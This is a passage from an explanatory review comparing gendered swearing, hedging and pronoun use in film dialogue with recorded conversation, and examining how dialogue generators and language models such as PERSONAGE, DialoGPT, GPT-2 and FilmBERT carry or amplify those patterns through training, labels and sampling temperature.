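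A few titles can also account for much of the swearing in a collection. *Weird Science* supplied more than 7 percent of the swearing in the 1980s teen films. SydTV contains dialogue from 66 episodes of American television series. "Fuck", "fucking" and "shit" are among the five most frequent of the eight swear words studied in it, but each occurs in only 15 or 16 episodes.

Some of the heavy swearers on television are women. Bednarek (2015), in *"Wicked" women in contemporary pop culture*, studied the heroines of *Weeds*, *Nurse Jackie* and *Saving Grace*, who respectively deal drugs, take pills and drink. All three swear, against expectations of feminine speech. They were chosen because they are unusual, so they don't represent the average female character, but including their series in a dataset could make its gender gap in swearing much smaller.

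### Swearing in British conversation

The most detailed figures for real speech are British. Love (2021), in *Swearing in informal spoken English*, counted 16 swear words in two large collections of recorded conversation, one from the early 1990s and one from the mid-2010s. To compare men and women, Love used a sample of 250 speakers from each collection, chosen to be similar in gender, age, class and region. Men swore 3.2 times per thousand words in the 1990s sample and 1.8 times in the 2010s sample, while women swore 1.4 and 1.1 times. Because men's rate fell by 43 percent and women's by only 20 percent, men went from swearing 2.33 times as often as women to 1.68 times as often.

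In the full collections, the combined frequency of the 16 words fell from 1,822 to 1,320 per million, which the publisher, De Gruyter, announced in *Exploring Expletives* as a 27 percent decline in swearing. The drop in "bloody", from 647 to 128 per million, accounts for the entire decline. The other 15 words together rose slightly, from 1,175 to 1,192, and "shit" more than doubled. Since "bloody" is rare in American speech, the British decline is a poor guide to how swearing in American films should have changed.

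The narrowing of the gender gap is also uncertain. Most of the 1990s speakers did not know they were being recorded, while everyone in the 2010s had consented, and Love suspects that this made the later speakers swear a little less. If being aware of the recording inhibited men more than women, it would also have narrowed the gap. The 1990s sample may also be unusual. Its working-class speakers swore almost five times as often as its middle-class speakers, and Love suggests that a few of them may have distorted the figures.

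The result also depends on which words are counted. Love counted only words that are nearly always taboo. The linguist Tony McEnery had earlier searched recordings from the same 1990s collection for a much longer list of "bad language", including many insults. He found that men and women were equally likely to use it, though men chose stronger words. The teen films show a similar difference in strength, so the screenwriters may have been fairly accurate on this point.

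In 2016, newspapers reported that British women had overtaken men in using "fuck". According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, women's rate had risen from 167 uses per million words in the early 1990s to 546, while men's had fallen from 1,000 to 540. The paper also reported that women's use had risen by more than 500 percent, but its own figures show a rise of about 227 percent. The claim that women had overtaken men came from the project that produced the 2010s recordings, and according to a news story reposted by SermonAudio, only half of those recordings had been transcribed at the time. A lead of six uses per million words could easily disappear when the other half is added.

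Love's rates for men and women combine all 16 words, so they can't show who used this word more in the finished collection. The claim may have some basis, since another linguist, Karin Aijmer, found that young women were the main users of "fucking" as an intensifier in the same recordings. But the finished data don't support the broader idea that women now swear more than men.

### Swearing in American conversation

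In the United States, men accounted for 67 percent of the swearing researchers recorded in public places in 1986 and 55 percent in 2006, according to Jay's *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words*. These are shares, but they are easier to convert to rates than shares from films are, because men and women talk about equally in real life. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) cites recordings of 396 people, mostly university students, in which women spoke an average of 16,215 words a day and men 15,669. If men and women were equally present where Jay's researchers listened, and talked as much as in those recordings, men swore about 2.1 times as often per word as women in 1986 and 1.3 times as often in 2006.

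Jay counted "oh my god" as swearing, but Love did not. The phrase made up 24 percent of women's swearing in 2006, and women were five times as likely as men to say it. Without it, men's share of that year's swearing would have been about 60 percent instead of 55.

The gap between men and women in the use of strong words was much larger in telephone calls between strangers. Language Log's *Male and female word usage* (2014) analysed the Fisher corpus, a collection of American calls from 2003 with more than 10,000 speakers. Men said "shit" 98 times per million words and women 15 times. Women said "gosh" more than four times as often as men and "goodness" more than five times as often, which suggests women were replacing stronger words with milder ones.

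But people swear far less when talking to strangers. SydTV's *Comparison of four swear/taboo word forms* cites a collection of everyday American conversation from the 1990s in which "shit" occurs about 360 times per million words, nearly four times the men's rate in the calls. Whom people are talking to can make as much difference as their gender. Individuals also vary widely. Jay cites a study that recorded people over two days and found that some did not swear at all, while one person used 34 swear words per thousand words.

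Not everyone accepts that men swear more. Gauthier and Guille point to several surveys in which men and women differed mainly in which swear words they used and in what situations, rather than how often. This fits McEnery's result with the longer list, but not Love's or the Fisher figures. The disagreement seems to depend largely on which words are counted and who is listening.

### Do films exaggerate the gap?

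The most direct comparison is Ciecka's short student report, *Investigating the Prevalence of Stereotypical Language in Actual and Movie Conversations*. It suggests that screenwriters created gender differences that real speakers didn't have. Ciecka searched film scripts and Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls from 1990 and 1991, for the same speech markers. In the films, men and women differed significantly in profanity, hedges and formality, mostly as Lakoff's account predicts. In the calls, women didn't swear less or hedge more than men, and their language was less formal than men's.

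The report gives no figures, so we can't tell how large the differences in the films were. A significant difference in one collection and none in another also doesn't prove that the two collections differ, because the second may have had too little data. This is a real risk for swearing, which is rare in calls between strangers. Language Log's analysis of Switchboard covers only 520 speakers. The Fisher corpus has about 20 times as many, and it shows a clear gap between men and women.

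Teen films can be roughly compared with Jay's figures, which come from the same country and much the same decades. Male characters do 72 percent of the swearing in the films. That would match the real ratio of 2.1 from 1986 if they spoke about 55 percent of the words, and the ratio of 1.3 from 2006 if they spoke about 67 percent. Both shares are believable for Hollywood films. The films would exaggerate the gap only if female characters had close to half of the dialogue, or if the gap on screen stayed the same while the real one narrowed. The comparison is inconclusive because the studies used different word lists, but the 72 percent figure is not in itself a sign of exaggeration.

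Films and real speech can also be compared across the whole vocabulary, by testing how well computer programs guess a speaker's gender. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Lexical Differences Between Genders in Telephone Conversations*, Boulis and Ostendorf (2005) trained several programs on one side of each call in the Fisher corpus. The Naive Bayes method was right for 83.0 percent of the callers, compared with 73.6 percent of Schofield and Mehr's film characters. The best program reached 92.5 percent when it could also use pairs of words. If screenwriters had greatly exaggerated the differences between men's and women's speech, one might expect film characters to be easier to classify than callers.

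But the callers' program learned from about 15,000 samples of speech, compared with roughly 1,100 film characters, and half of the callers' samples had more than 950 words. The transcripts also kept laughter and hesitations, and callers often gave their names. These advantages could explain the whole difference, so the comparison doesn't show that film characters talk more alike than real people do. The callers' results still show that real men and women, at least on the phone with strangers, differ in their vocabulary more than critics of the stereotypes might expect.

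Speakers' word choice depended heavily on the listener's gender. Using single words, a program could tell a woman talking to a woman from a man talking to a man 98.9 percent of the time, but in calls between a man and a woman, it could tell which of them was speaking only 69 percent of the time. Boulis and Ostendorf found swear words especially characteristic of calls between men, and Jay also reports that both men and women swear more among their own gender.

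Women in films mostly address men, while men mostly address each other. Even if a screenwriter made every character swear exactly as much as a real person would with the same listener, the female characters would swear less than real women do on average, because they are usually in mixed company. A gap that looks like exaggeration could therefore come from the shortage of scenes between women. Researchers cannot separate these two explanations with a word list unless they also record who is being addressed.

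The situations shown in films also affect how much characters swear. Two thirds of the swearing in Jay's data expressed anger or frustration, and films have more fights, chases and break-ups than ordinary life. Screenwriters also often use swearing to establish a character quickly, according to *Swearing in the Movies* (Xavier, 2024). Both factors would widen the gender gap in swearing wherever men get most of the violent scenes and rough parts.

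Only some films and series contain more swearing than real conversation. In SydTV's episodes, "shit" is about 1.2 times as frequent as in recorded American conversation, and the difference is larger for "fuck", "fucking" and "ass". But a collection of 22,000 American soap opera transcripts, with about 100 million words, contains no instances of "shit", "fuck" or "fucking", because broadcasters' rules prohibit them. People may swear less when they know they are being recorded, so the true rate in conversation could be higher. None of these figures is broken down by gender.

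Films seem to have the direction of the difference right, since men swear more in most of the recordings of real speech and use stronger words. It is unclear whether films exaggerate the gap, because the best rates for real speech are British, the American calls are between strangers, and the film counts cover either one genre or many decades mixed together. Mixing decades matters because the gap in real speech has probably narrowed. A script from 1985 may have been accurate when it was written, but a model trained on it could still learn an outdated difference.

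### Hedges, tag questions and hesitation

Films look less accurate on hedging. Ciecka found that women hedged more than men in scripts but not in the calls, and the Fisher data go against the stereotype for at least one common hedge. Men said "sort" 629 times per million words and women 380 times, and in casual talk most of these are presumably "sort of". Lakoff's claim that women use more intensifiers has better support. Women said "so" about 17 percent more often than men in the calls, and Schofield and Mehr also found it more often in women's lines in films.

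Hedges may be scarce in scripts for both genders, since Levshina notes that film and television dialogue has fewer vague expressions than conversation does. If writers cut most uses of "sort of" but keep a few for a nervous heroine, they turn an ordinary habit of speech into a sign of character. This pattern would fit Ciecka's result, but nobody seems to have tested for it.

There is even less evidence on tag questions. Ciecka searched for a comma followed by a phrase such as "isn't it" and a question mark, but does not list tag questions among the features that differed in the films. Screenwriters choose their punctuation, while transcribers have to guess it, so the search may not work equally well on scripts and call transcripts.

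Scripts also leave out some of the strongest differences in real speech. In the Fisher calls, the word that most strongly marked men was "uh", which they said 11,863 times per million words, compared with 4,651 for women. It separates men from women better than any swear word does, but it is not much of a stereotype, because few viewers would think of it as masculine. Women laughed more and used more listening signals such as "mhm" and "uh-huh", which encourage a speaker to go on. Pilán and colleagues cite a comparison of real and scripted conversations in which the scripts contained no such signals.

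Pronoun use differs between films and real speech. In both the calls and films, women said "he" more than men did. But women in the calls also said "she" 63 percent more often than men and "her" 81 percent more often, while in the films Schofield and Mehr studied, both words were more typical of men. Real women talk a great deal about other women, including daughters, mothers and friends, whereas women in films mostly talk about men.

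## How is film dialogue turned into generated character speech?

The earliest method counted a film character's verbal habits and copied them. Later systems trained a neural network on the scripts, and most current ones give a general-purpose language model a description of the character and ask for lines. All three methods can carry gender differences from the scripts into the generated speech, though the earliest happened to block the most obvious difference.

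### Copying a character's habits

Games need a lot of dialogue, which writers have traditionally produced by hand. *All the World's a Stage* (Lin and Walker, 2011) described a way to give the characters of *SpyFeet*, an outdoor role-playing game, speaking styles drawn from films. Lin and Walker took 862 scripts with about 7,400 characters from the Internet Movie Script Database and sorted the lines by character. Walker, Lin and Sawyer released the collection with *An Annotated Corpus of Film Dialogue for Learning and Characterizing Character Style* (2012), and UC Santa Cruz later updated it as Film Corpus 2.0.

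For each character with at least 60 turns, a program counted taboo words, tag questions, hedges, emphatic words such as "really", hesitations and many other features. Linguists list several of these as markers of gendered speech, but Lin and Walker chose them because earlier research had linked them to personality and social class.

The program then compared each character with other characters of the same gender. If *x* is how often a character uses a feature, and that gender's characters have the average *x̄* and the standard deviation *s*, the character's score is

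$$z=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{s}$$

A score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Lin and Walker kept every feature that scored above 1 or below -1, and these made up the character's profile.

Annie in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* scored 10.6 for hesitations such as "um" and "uh", far above other women in films. She also often began her turns by agreeing (8.1) and used many tag questions (3.3). Her scores for "really" (1.6), "sort of" (1.4) and "I think" (1.0) were lower. She used fewer long words (-1.3) and prepositions (-2.7) than other women.

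These scores controlled PERSONAGE, a program that builds sentences from the content of a message according to adjustable settings. Lin and Walker started from a neutral default and changed 10 to 30 settings to match each character's profile. For Annie, they set tag questions, hedges, emphatic words and filled pauses to the maximum of 1, and stuttering to 0.54.

In one *SpyFeet* message, a character respects someone called Wolf but is not close to him. With Indiana Jones's settings, PERSONAGE generated "Wolf isn't my close friend. But I respect him." Annie's version opens with "I see, I am not sure" and ends with "he isn't my close friend, is he?" The version for Vincent, the hitman in *Pulp Fiction*, includes "my damn close friend".

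Annie's line has a tag question because she uses more of them than other women do. Her boyfriend Alvy also uses more than other men do. In *Character Modeling through Dialogue for Expressive Natural Language Generation* (Lin, 2016), her score of 3.28 and his score of 2.12 both raised the tag-question setting to the maximum. Annie's line also has a hedge, and Vincent's has a swear word, so the pair could pass for a textbook example of gender stereotyping.

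Scoring women only against other women and men only against other men hides the average difference between the two groups. Suppose that women in films end 3 percent of their sentences with a tag question on average and men 2 percent, with a standard deviation of one percentage point for both. A woman at 3 percent and a man at 2 percent both score 0 and get the neutral default. A woman at 4 percent and a man at 3 percent both score 1 and also get the same setting as each other. The method therefore unintentionally removes the gap in the scripts from the generated speech.

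The method can even reverse a gender gap. Suppose men in films average five swear words per thousand and women average two, with a standard deviation of two for women. A woman who uses five per thousand scores 1.5, which is enough to make her game character swear, but a man who swears at the same rate scores 0, so his character doesn't.

A different comparison group would change the result. Lin notes that one could also compare a woman with all characters, or only with women in action films. In a later study of the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, Lin compared each of the seven main characters with the whole cast, four men and three women. Any difference between the women's and men's speech in that show can then appear in a character's profile as a personal trait. Penny's profile included emotional words and greetings, but also swearing, which goes against the usual gender pattern.

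Lin also tested whether people could recognise the characters in the generated lines. Twenty-nine people read scenes from the films and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how closely lines generated from six profiles resembled each film character. For Alvy, Annie, Indiana Jones and Vincent, the lines from the character's own profile got the highest rating, though for Annie they scored only 4.3 against 4.2 for lines from Alvy's. Raters found lines from Vincent's profile more like Marion from *Indiana Jones* than lines from her own (4.2 against 3.1), and more like Mia from *Pulp Fiction* than lines from hers (4.3 against 3.6). Mia has only 81 lines in the film, which may be too few for a good profile.

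Generating speech from a profile of women as a group would have carried gender patterns into the game much more directly. Lin and Walker trained programs to tell groups of characters apart. One could distinguish women in dramas from men in adventure films 74 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, though that result mixes gender with genre. They left generation from group models to future work, and Lin's 2016 thesis reports that these models were not useful for it. A program that sorts characters needs only the few features that separate the groups. For example, it can tell Tarantino's characters from Hitchcock's by checking for swearing, but swearing alone is not enough to build a voice.

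### Training a network on the scripts

A neural network learns to generate dialogue without a list of markers. During training, it takes the start of a conversation and predicts the next turn one word at a time, and each correction makes the screenwriter's words more probable. The network can learn any pattern that improves its predictions, including differences between men's and women's lines that no linguist has described.

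Researchers can train such a network with or without labels for who is speaking. *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) describes doing both with the Cornell corpus. One version received only the lines, and the other also received labels for the speaker and the person addressed. The labels identified individual characters, so two characters called Jack in different films had different labels. These labels don't record gender, but the network learns to associate each one with regular patterns in that character's lines, including gendered habits.

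Conditioning means giving a generator a label, name or description to shape what it writes. In *Generating Stylistic and Personalized Dialogues for Virtual Agents in Narratives*, Xu, Charles and Hargood (2023) conditioned on personality. They took DialoGPT, a model already trained on Reddit conversations, and fine-tuned it on film scripts, which means they trained it further on this smaller, chosen set of texts. Another program had rated each character's extraversion, emotional stability and agreeableness from the character's lines. DialoGPT learned to predict each turn from the previous turns and these ratings.

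Xu and colleagues used no gender label, but a personality rating based on someone's words can partly stand in for one. If the rating program treats swearing as a sign of low agreeableness, more men than women will count as disagreeable. Speech generated for a disagreeable character may then also include other habits from men's lines. The paper gives no results by gender, so this is only a possibility. Gendered habits in the output could also come from the Reddit conversations.

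There is better evidence that a model can learn several speech habits from a single label. Oraby, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Neural MultiVoice Models for Expressing Novel Personalities in Dialog*, trained a network on about 88,000 restaurant descriptions that PERSONAGE had generated in five personalities. Each description had a single personality label, which stood for 36 style settings. The network learned to reproduce each personality's style from the label alone. Its "disagreeable" output had short sentences and roughly 100 times as many expletives as its "conscientious" output. A "female" label on film dialogue could similarly lead a model to produce hedges, apologies and talk about men together.

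An earlier network trained on the same descriptions without labels wrote accurate sentences but varied their style less. Oraby and colleagues explain that such networks treat rare styles much like noise. Women speak fewer than half the lines in film scripts, so a network trained on them without labels might produce speech closer to men's, though the restaurant experiment didn't test that.

Combining two labels could have a stronger effect than either label alone. The "disagreeable" and "unconscientious" voices averaged 2.26 and 2.88 expletives, but the two labels together produced 3.16. So a generator conditioned on both "woman" and "police captain" won't necessarily produce speech halfway between what each label produces alone.

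Subtitles usually lack speaker labels. Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021), in *Gender Bias, Social Bias and Representation*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on subtitles from more than 2,000 films and had it continue lines in the style of Bollywood. After a question about what the police had to say, the model produced "They don't have a witness, madam." Another sample included "Sir, please listen to me." The model had no information about who was speaking, but it still wrote men and women into the scene, and it generates each later line from text that includes those words.

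Two people with experience of the Bollywood film industry then tried to pick out the generated samples from a mix of five real excerpts and six generated ones. One mistook four of the generated samples for real, and the other mistook three. Random guessing would lead to three such mistakes on average, so the samples were at least plausible, but a test this small can't show much more.

### Asking for a male or female voice

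Some researchers have used the character's gender itself as a label. For *PRODIGy*, Occhipinti, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023) took about 20,000 dialogues from the Cornell corpus, kept its gender labels, and added a personality type and a short biography for each main character. They fine-tuned DialoGPT several times, with different parts of this profile or none, and compared how well the versions predicted new dialogue.

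Perplexity was 541 without a profile and 88 with the gender label. It is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Occhipinti and colleagues suggest that the gendered language Schofield and Mehr found in the corpus may explain the improvement, and that it could be a sign of stereotyped roles.

The improvement is too large for that explanation. A label with two possible values can supply at most one bit of information about an entire reply, the equivalent of one answer to a yes-or-no question. If the perplexity is per word, as is usual, the drop from 541 to 88 amounts to

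$$\log_2\frac{541}{88}\approx 2.6\text{ bits for every word.}$$

Other labels helped almost as much, with a perplexity of 89 for personality type and 98 for the biography. The model's first guess at the next word was right 30.6 percent of the time with the gender label and 29.8 percent without it, though the right word was more often among its top ten guesses. Most of the drop in perplexity probably comes from a weakness in the version without a profile, perhaps in how it handled the input format. Gendered language may explain a small part of it.

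Occhipinti and colleagues also give an example in which a man describes what he sees in his childhood bedroom. The model conditioned on "male" has him say he wants to "put an end to this shit". They call the swear word a stereotypical male pattern. Testing whether the label caused the swearing would require generating the scene many times with each label and comparing the results.

Readers did not seem to mind when replies were not based on the character's gender. Six students ranked replies from the different versions, sometimes with the character's profile in view. Seeing the profile made them more likely to prefer replies based on personality or biography to those from the version without a profile. Their preference for replies based on gender fell slightly, from 45.4 to 44.0 percent.

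Su, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Prototype-to-Style*, went further and built a system that answers in a "male" or "female" style on request. It looks up a reply that a person once wrote to a similar message, deletes the words typical of a particular style, and has a network based on GPT-2 write a new reply from what remains. To find the words to delete, it uses pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word *x* occurs in replies of style *s* with how often it would if the two were unrelated:

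$$\text{PMI}(x;s)=\log\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}$$

If a quarter of all replies are in the male style, but three quarters of the replies containing "bro" are, then "bro" is three times as common in male-style replies as in replies overall. The system counts a word as stylistic for a given style if its score is at least three quarters of the highest score any word has for that style.

Training then penalizes a mistake on one of these stylistic words 20 percent more than a mistake on any other word. If a stylistic word makes up 2 percent of the choices at some point in the training text, an ideally trained network would give it a probability of about 2.4 percent. For a rare stylistic word that is more frequent in one style than in another, the ratio between the two frequencies would hardly change, but the absolute difference would grow by about a fifth.

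The replies came from Chinese social media, not from films. Five annotators read 200,000 of them and marked each as male, female or neutral in style, and a label counted if at least four agreed. Only 5,184 replies qualified as male and 10,710 as female, about 8 percent of the total. The annotators judged how a reply sounded, not who wrote it, so the labels reflect a shared belief about how men and women talk, and a system trained on them is designed to reproduce that stereotype.

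Its sample replies differ in content as well as style. In response to a message about working for money, the male version tells a "buddy" to hurry up and raise his salary, while the female version expresses hope that "our boyfriends" will get higher salaries. Five raters scored how strongly replies expressed the requested style, with 3 meaning no obvious style and 5 a very strong one. The system scored 3.75 for male replies and 3.64 for female ones, while GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning scored about 3 for both. The study counted the higher scores as a success, which they were by its own aims.

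Su and colleagues trained another version to give positive or negative replies, using 26 million responses from OpenSubtitles. The same technique could generate lines in the style of male or female film characters if someone labelled the subtitles by gender.

### Describing the character in a prompt

Current language models can play a character without further training if the user puts a name, a description or some sample lines in the prompt. *SpeechRole* (2025), a collection of role-playing dialogues, gives a typical template with spaces for the character's name, the script's title, a description and script excerpts. The template also prompts the model to use its "general knowledge of the character". A template in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) requires the model to keep strictly to the stated "Personality" and "Speech Style".

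Each of these items can introduce gender stereotypes. If the excerpts show a woman apologising in every scene, a model that imitates them well will make her apologise, regardless of its own tendencies. The writer of the description may call her "soft-spoken" because heroines usually talk that way. If the speech style is missing, the model has to infer one from her name, her role and what it learned from films, novels and the rest of its training text.

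Researchers use both templates to produce dialogue for training or testing other systems. A model trained on this dialogue can learn the gendered patterns of the model that wrote it, even if its own training data contains no film scripts.

Models given only a description of a character's style often slip out of character in longer conversations or when the scene changes, according to the survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026). Some systems therefore also supply the character's memories, extracted from scripts. This keeps the character more consistent but puts more of the screenwriter's choices into the prompt.

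Gendered language can enter generated speech even when a system separates what a character says from how the character says it. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025) describes a system that first drafts a reply meant to have no style, then rewrites it in the character's voice. In one example, the headmaster Dumbledore from *Harry Potter* answers a user who has just thanked him. The first draft already contains a gendered form of address, "my dear boy".

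Language models can also write the character descriptions themselves. In Chi and colleagues' study of film characters' opinions, a model read all of a character's lines and actions, on average 180 lines and 133 actions. It did so once each in the role of a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist, and wrote five observations each time. These 15 observations went into the prompt for the survey answers. If the model associates women with caring, it may pick out caring behaviour more readily in a woman's scenes.

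### How a difference in frequency reaches the output

A model trained to predict the next word learns how often each word follows a given context. Suppose that at a certain point in a line, characters swear a fraction *q* of the time, and the model gives swearing the probability *p*. The average penalty during training is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If swear words follow a man's name 2 percent of the time and a woman's name 1 percent of the time, the best prediction is 2 percent for men and 1 percent for women. The training procedure has no means of telling a harmful stereotype from a useful fact about grammar.

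In an example unrelated to gender, Khadilkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on Bollywood films from different periods and had each version complete the sentence "The ransom amount is" 100 times. The average ransom was about 600,000 rupees for films from 1950 to 1969 and nearly 30 million for films from 2000 to 2020. The increase was larger than inflation alone would explain, but the completions clearly reflected the trend of rising prices.

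Taking the gender labels out of the training text does not remove the pattern, because other words give clues about the speaker. In the screenplays that Khan and colleagues coded, men spoke 67 percent of the turns. With no clue at all, the best prediction for swearing in the example would be

$$0.67\times 2\%+0.33\times 1\%\approx 1.7\%$$

so an unidentified character would swear nearly as much as a man. A first name such as "James" brings the prediction close to 2 percent, and "Susan" brings it close to 1 percent.

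The gender of the person addressed is a weaker clue to the speaker's gender. Khan and colleagues found that men spoke 80 percent of the turns addressed to women and 60 percent of those addressed to men, so the word "madam" makes a male speaker somewhat more likely. The topic is also a clue. Women in film scripts say "he" and "him" more than men do, so a line about a boyfriend points towards a female speaker, and the model may adjust the rest of her vocabulary to match.

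Real models only approximate these ideal predictions, and companies train chat models further on examples of good answers, which may reduce swearing for every character. Only tests of the output can therefore show how large a gap remains.

### How sampling changes the gap

A model's predictions are probabilities, and a separate step picks the actual word. Most systems have a setting for this step called temperature. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

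$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest words, and higher ones give unlikely words more of a chance.

Suppose the model in the swearing example can choose only between a swear word and one harmless word. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities. For men, swearing falls from 2 percent to 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.98²), or about 0.04 percent. For women, it falls from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. Both swear less, but men now swear about four times as often as women instead of twice as often.

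| Temperature | Men's swear words per 10,000 choices | Women's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 913 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Always the likeliest word | 0 | 0 | none |

Amplification means that the gap between genders is larger in a model's output than in the text it learned from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 amplifies the gap here if it is measured as the ratio of the genders' swearing rates, which doubles, but not if it is measured as the difference between them, which shrinks from 100 swear words per 10,000 choices to about three.

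Swearing nearly disappears in the earlier example because there are only two options. If the harmless option is instead 49 different words, each about as likely as the man's swear word, a temperature of 0.5 leaves men's swearing at 2 percent and cuts women's to about 0.5 percent, so the ratio is again about 4.

Another common method, top-p sampling, drops the least likely words. The program adds words to a list, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a chosen total, and then picks only from that list. Suppose the total is 98.5 percent and there are two options, a harmless word and a swear word. For women, the harmless word has a probability of 99 percent, which is enough by itself, so they never swear. For men, it has a probability of only 98 percent, so the swear word stays on the list and they still swear 2 percent of the time. Occhipinti and colleagues used top-p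 sampling to generate the replies that their students ranked.

Always choosing the most likely word removes swearing in the example because swearing is rare. With a more common speech marker, such as an apology, the same rule can turn a small difference between women's and men's lines into an absolute one. If a woman's reply begins with "Sorry" 55 percent of the time and a man's 45 percent, the rule will make the woman apologise every time and the man never.

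A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely word more often, which can widen small differences in how it describes women and men. Chi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 to keep their character descriptions consistent. Suppose a model is choosing between two words and, at a temperature of 1, picks "caring" 55 percent of the time for a woman and 45 percent for a man. At 0.1, it would pick "caring" about 88 percent of the time for the woman and 12 percent for the man.

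## Do models take over gender patterns from film text?

Training on film subtitles can change which words a language model associates with men and with women. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows whether it also makes a model write male and female characters differently. Of the two closest studies, one examined associations inside a model trained on subtitles, and the other had an already trained model answer survey questions as film characters.

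### Continuing BERT's training on subtitles

Google released the language model BERT in 2018, after training it on Wikipedia and books to guess hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Bertsch and colleagues continued this training on OpenSubtitles and called the result FilmBERT. They also sorted the feature films by decade and trained eleven more models, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s, starting from the original BERT each time.

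The researchers tested FilmBERT with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The lesbian person in a wheelchair feels ...". Each sentence had a gender term, a disability term, both or neither. Another program rated the model's guesses from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average rating after gender terms rose from -0.0021 to 0.0006, although the researchers had expected film text to make these guesses more negative. The change was statistically significant but tiny.

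For the sentence about the wheelchair, the original BERT predicted words like "uncomfortable", "isolated" and "helpless", while FilmBERT's predictions included "right", "good" and "normal". Bertsch and colleagues mention that films may have made BERT less prejudiced, but they don't trust the test. Films show who their characters are, so the dialogue rarely contains words like "lesbian" or "deaf". BERT handles rare words badly, and it may have partly lost what it had learned about these during the extra training. The researchers also couldn't reproduce an earlier study's results with the original BERT. Sentences without any identity term scored highest in that study but lowest in theirs.

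Their other examples give more reason for doubt. After "the polygender person with a mental illness advises", BERT guessed "suicide", "caution" and "treatment", while FilmBERT guessed "him", "me" and "us". FilmBERT may simply have learned that people in films often end a sentence with a pronoun, which is neither positive nor negative. The average for sentences without identity terms rose more than twice as much as the average for gender terms, but there were only 14 such sentences and the rise was not significant. The test also pooled all the gender terms, so it can't show whether film text affected guesses about women differently from guesses about men.

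### How the association test works

Bertsch and colleagues tested the decade models with the sentence embedding association test, which May, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). A model like BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and gives similar lists to sentences it treats as similar. The test checks, for example, whether sentences about men are closer to sentences about careers, and sentences about women closer to sentences about family.

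The sentences are deliberately bland, such as "This is Katie" or "Adam is here", so that the name or word in them should make most of the difference. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Let *A* be the career sentences and *B* the family sentences. The score of a sentence *w* is its average similarity to the career sentences minus its average similarity to the family sentences:

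$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If *X* is the set of sentences with men's names and *Y* the set with women's names, the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w)}$$

where SD is the standard deviation of all the scores together. A positive *d* means that the model links men with careers more than it links women with them. Zero means no difference, and a negative *d* means the reverse of the stereotype.

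Suppose Paul, Adam, Katie and Amy each have one sentence, with scores of 0.06, 0.04, -0.01 and -0.03. The men's average is 0.05 and the women's is -0.02, a difference of 0.07. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.042, so *d* is about 1.7. To check whether chance could produce this difference, the test divides the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. There are six ways to do this, and only the real division gives a difference of 0.07, so *p* is 1/6. The effect is large, but four names are too few for it to be significant. Real tests use longer lists and put each name into several sentences.

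The significance test is one-sided, so if a model links careers more strongly with women than with men, the result can't be significant, however large the effect.

May and colleagues warn that the test can detect bias but can't show its absence. Some of their results also made little sense, such as one version of BERT that strongly associated men with maths over the arts but didn't clearly associate them with science over the arts, although the two stereotypes are nearly the same. They concluded that an association found by the test might not hold for other names or sentences.

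### What the decade models learned

Six of the tests concern gender stereotypes about work and study. They compare careers with family, maths with the arts, and science with the arts, each once with first names and once with general terms such as "woman" and "she". Bertsch and colleagues found significant associations on five of the six tests in both the 1910s and the 1920s models. Models of later decades had fewer significant associations, and most were weaker. The link between women's names and family lasted longest and was still strong in the 2000s model.

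The table summarises the effect sizes they published. The averages are simple means of the six tests.

| Decade of the films | Average effect size | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1920s | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 1930s | -0.34 | 0.08 | -1.10 |
| 1940s | 0.12 | 0.44 | -0.22 |
| 1950s | 0.19 | 0.63 | -0.07 |
| 1960s | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 1970s | 0.00 | 0.56 | -0.48 |
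| 1980s | -0.07 | 0.36 | -0.70 |
| 1990s | 0.05 | 0.51 | -0.72 |
| 2000s | -0.15 | 0.57 | -0.65 |
| 2010s | 0.09 | 0.53 | -0.23 |

The associations fall sharply in the 1930s, partly return by the 1960s, and run in both directions from the 1970s on. The largest effect, -1.10, is in the 1930s model, which linked maths far more with women than with men. If the researchers used the one-directional test as May and colleagues designed it, a count of significant results leaves out such reversals. It is hard to believe that BERT learned this association from 1930s films, so an effect of this size suggests that the test is noisy.

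Chance can't easily explain the results for the 1910s and 1920s models, the two earliest, though. They have ten significant results between them, while chance would produce about three at the 5 percent level across all 66 tests (six for each of the eleven models).

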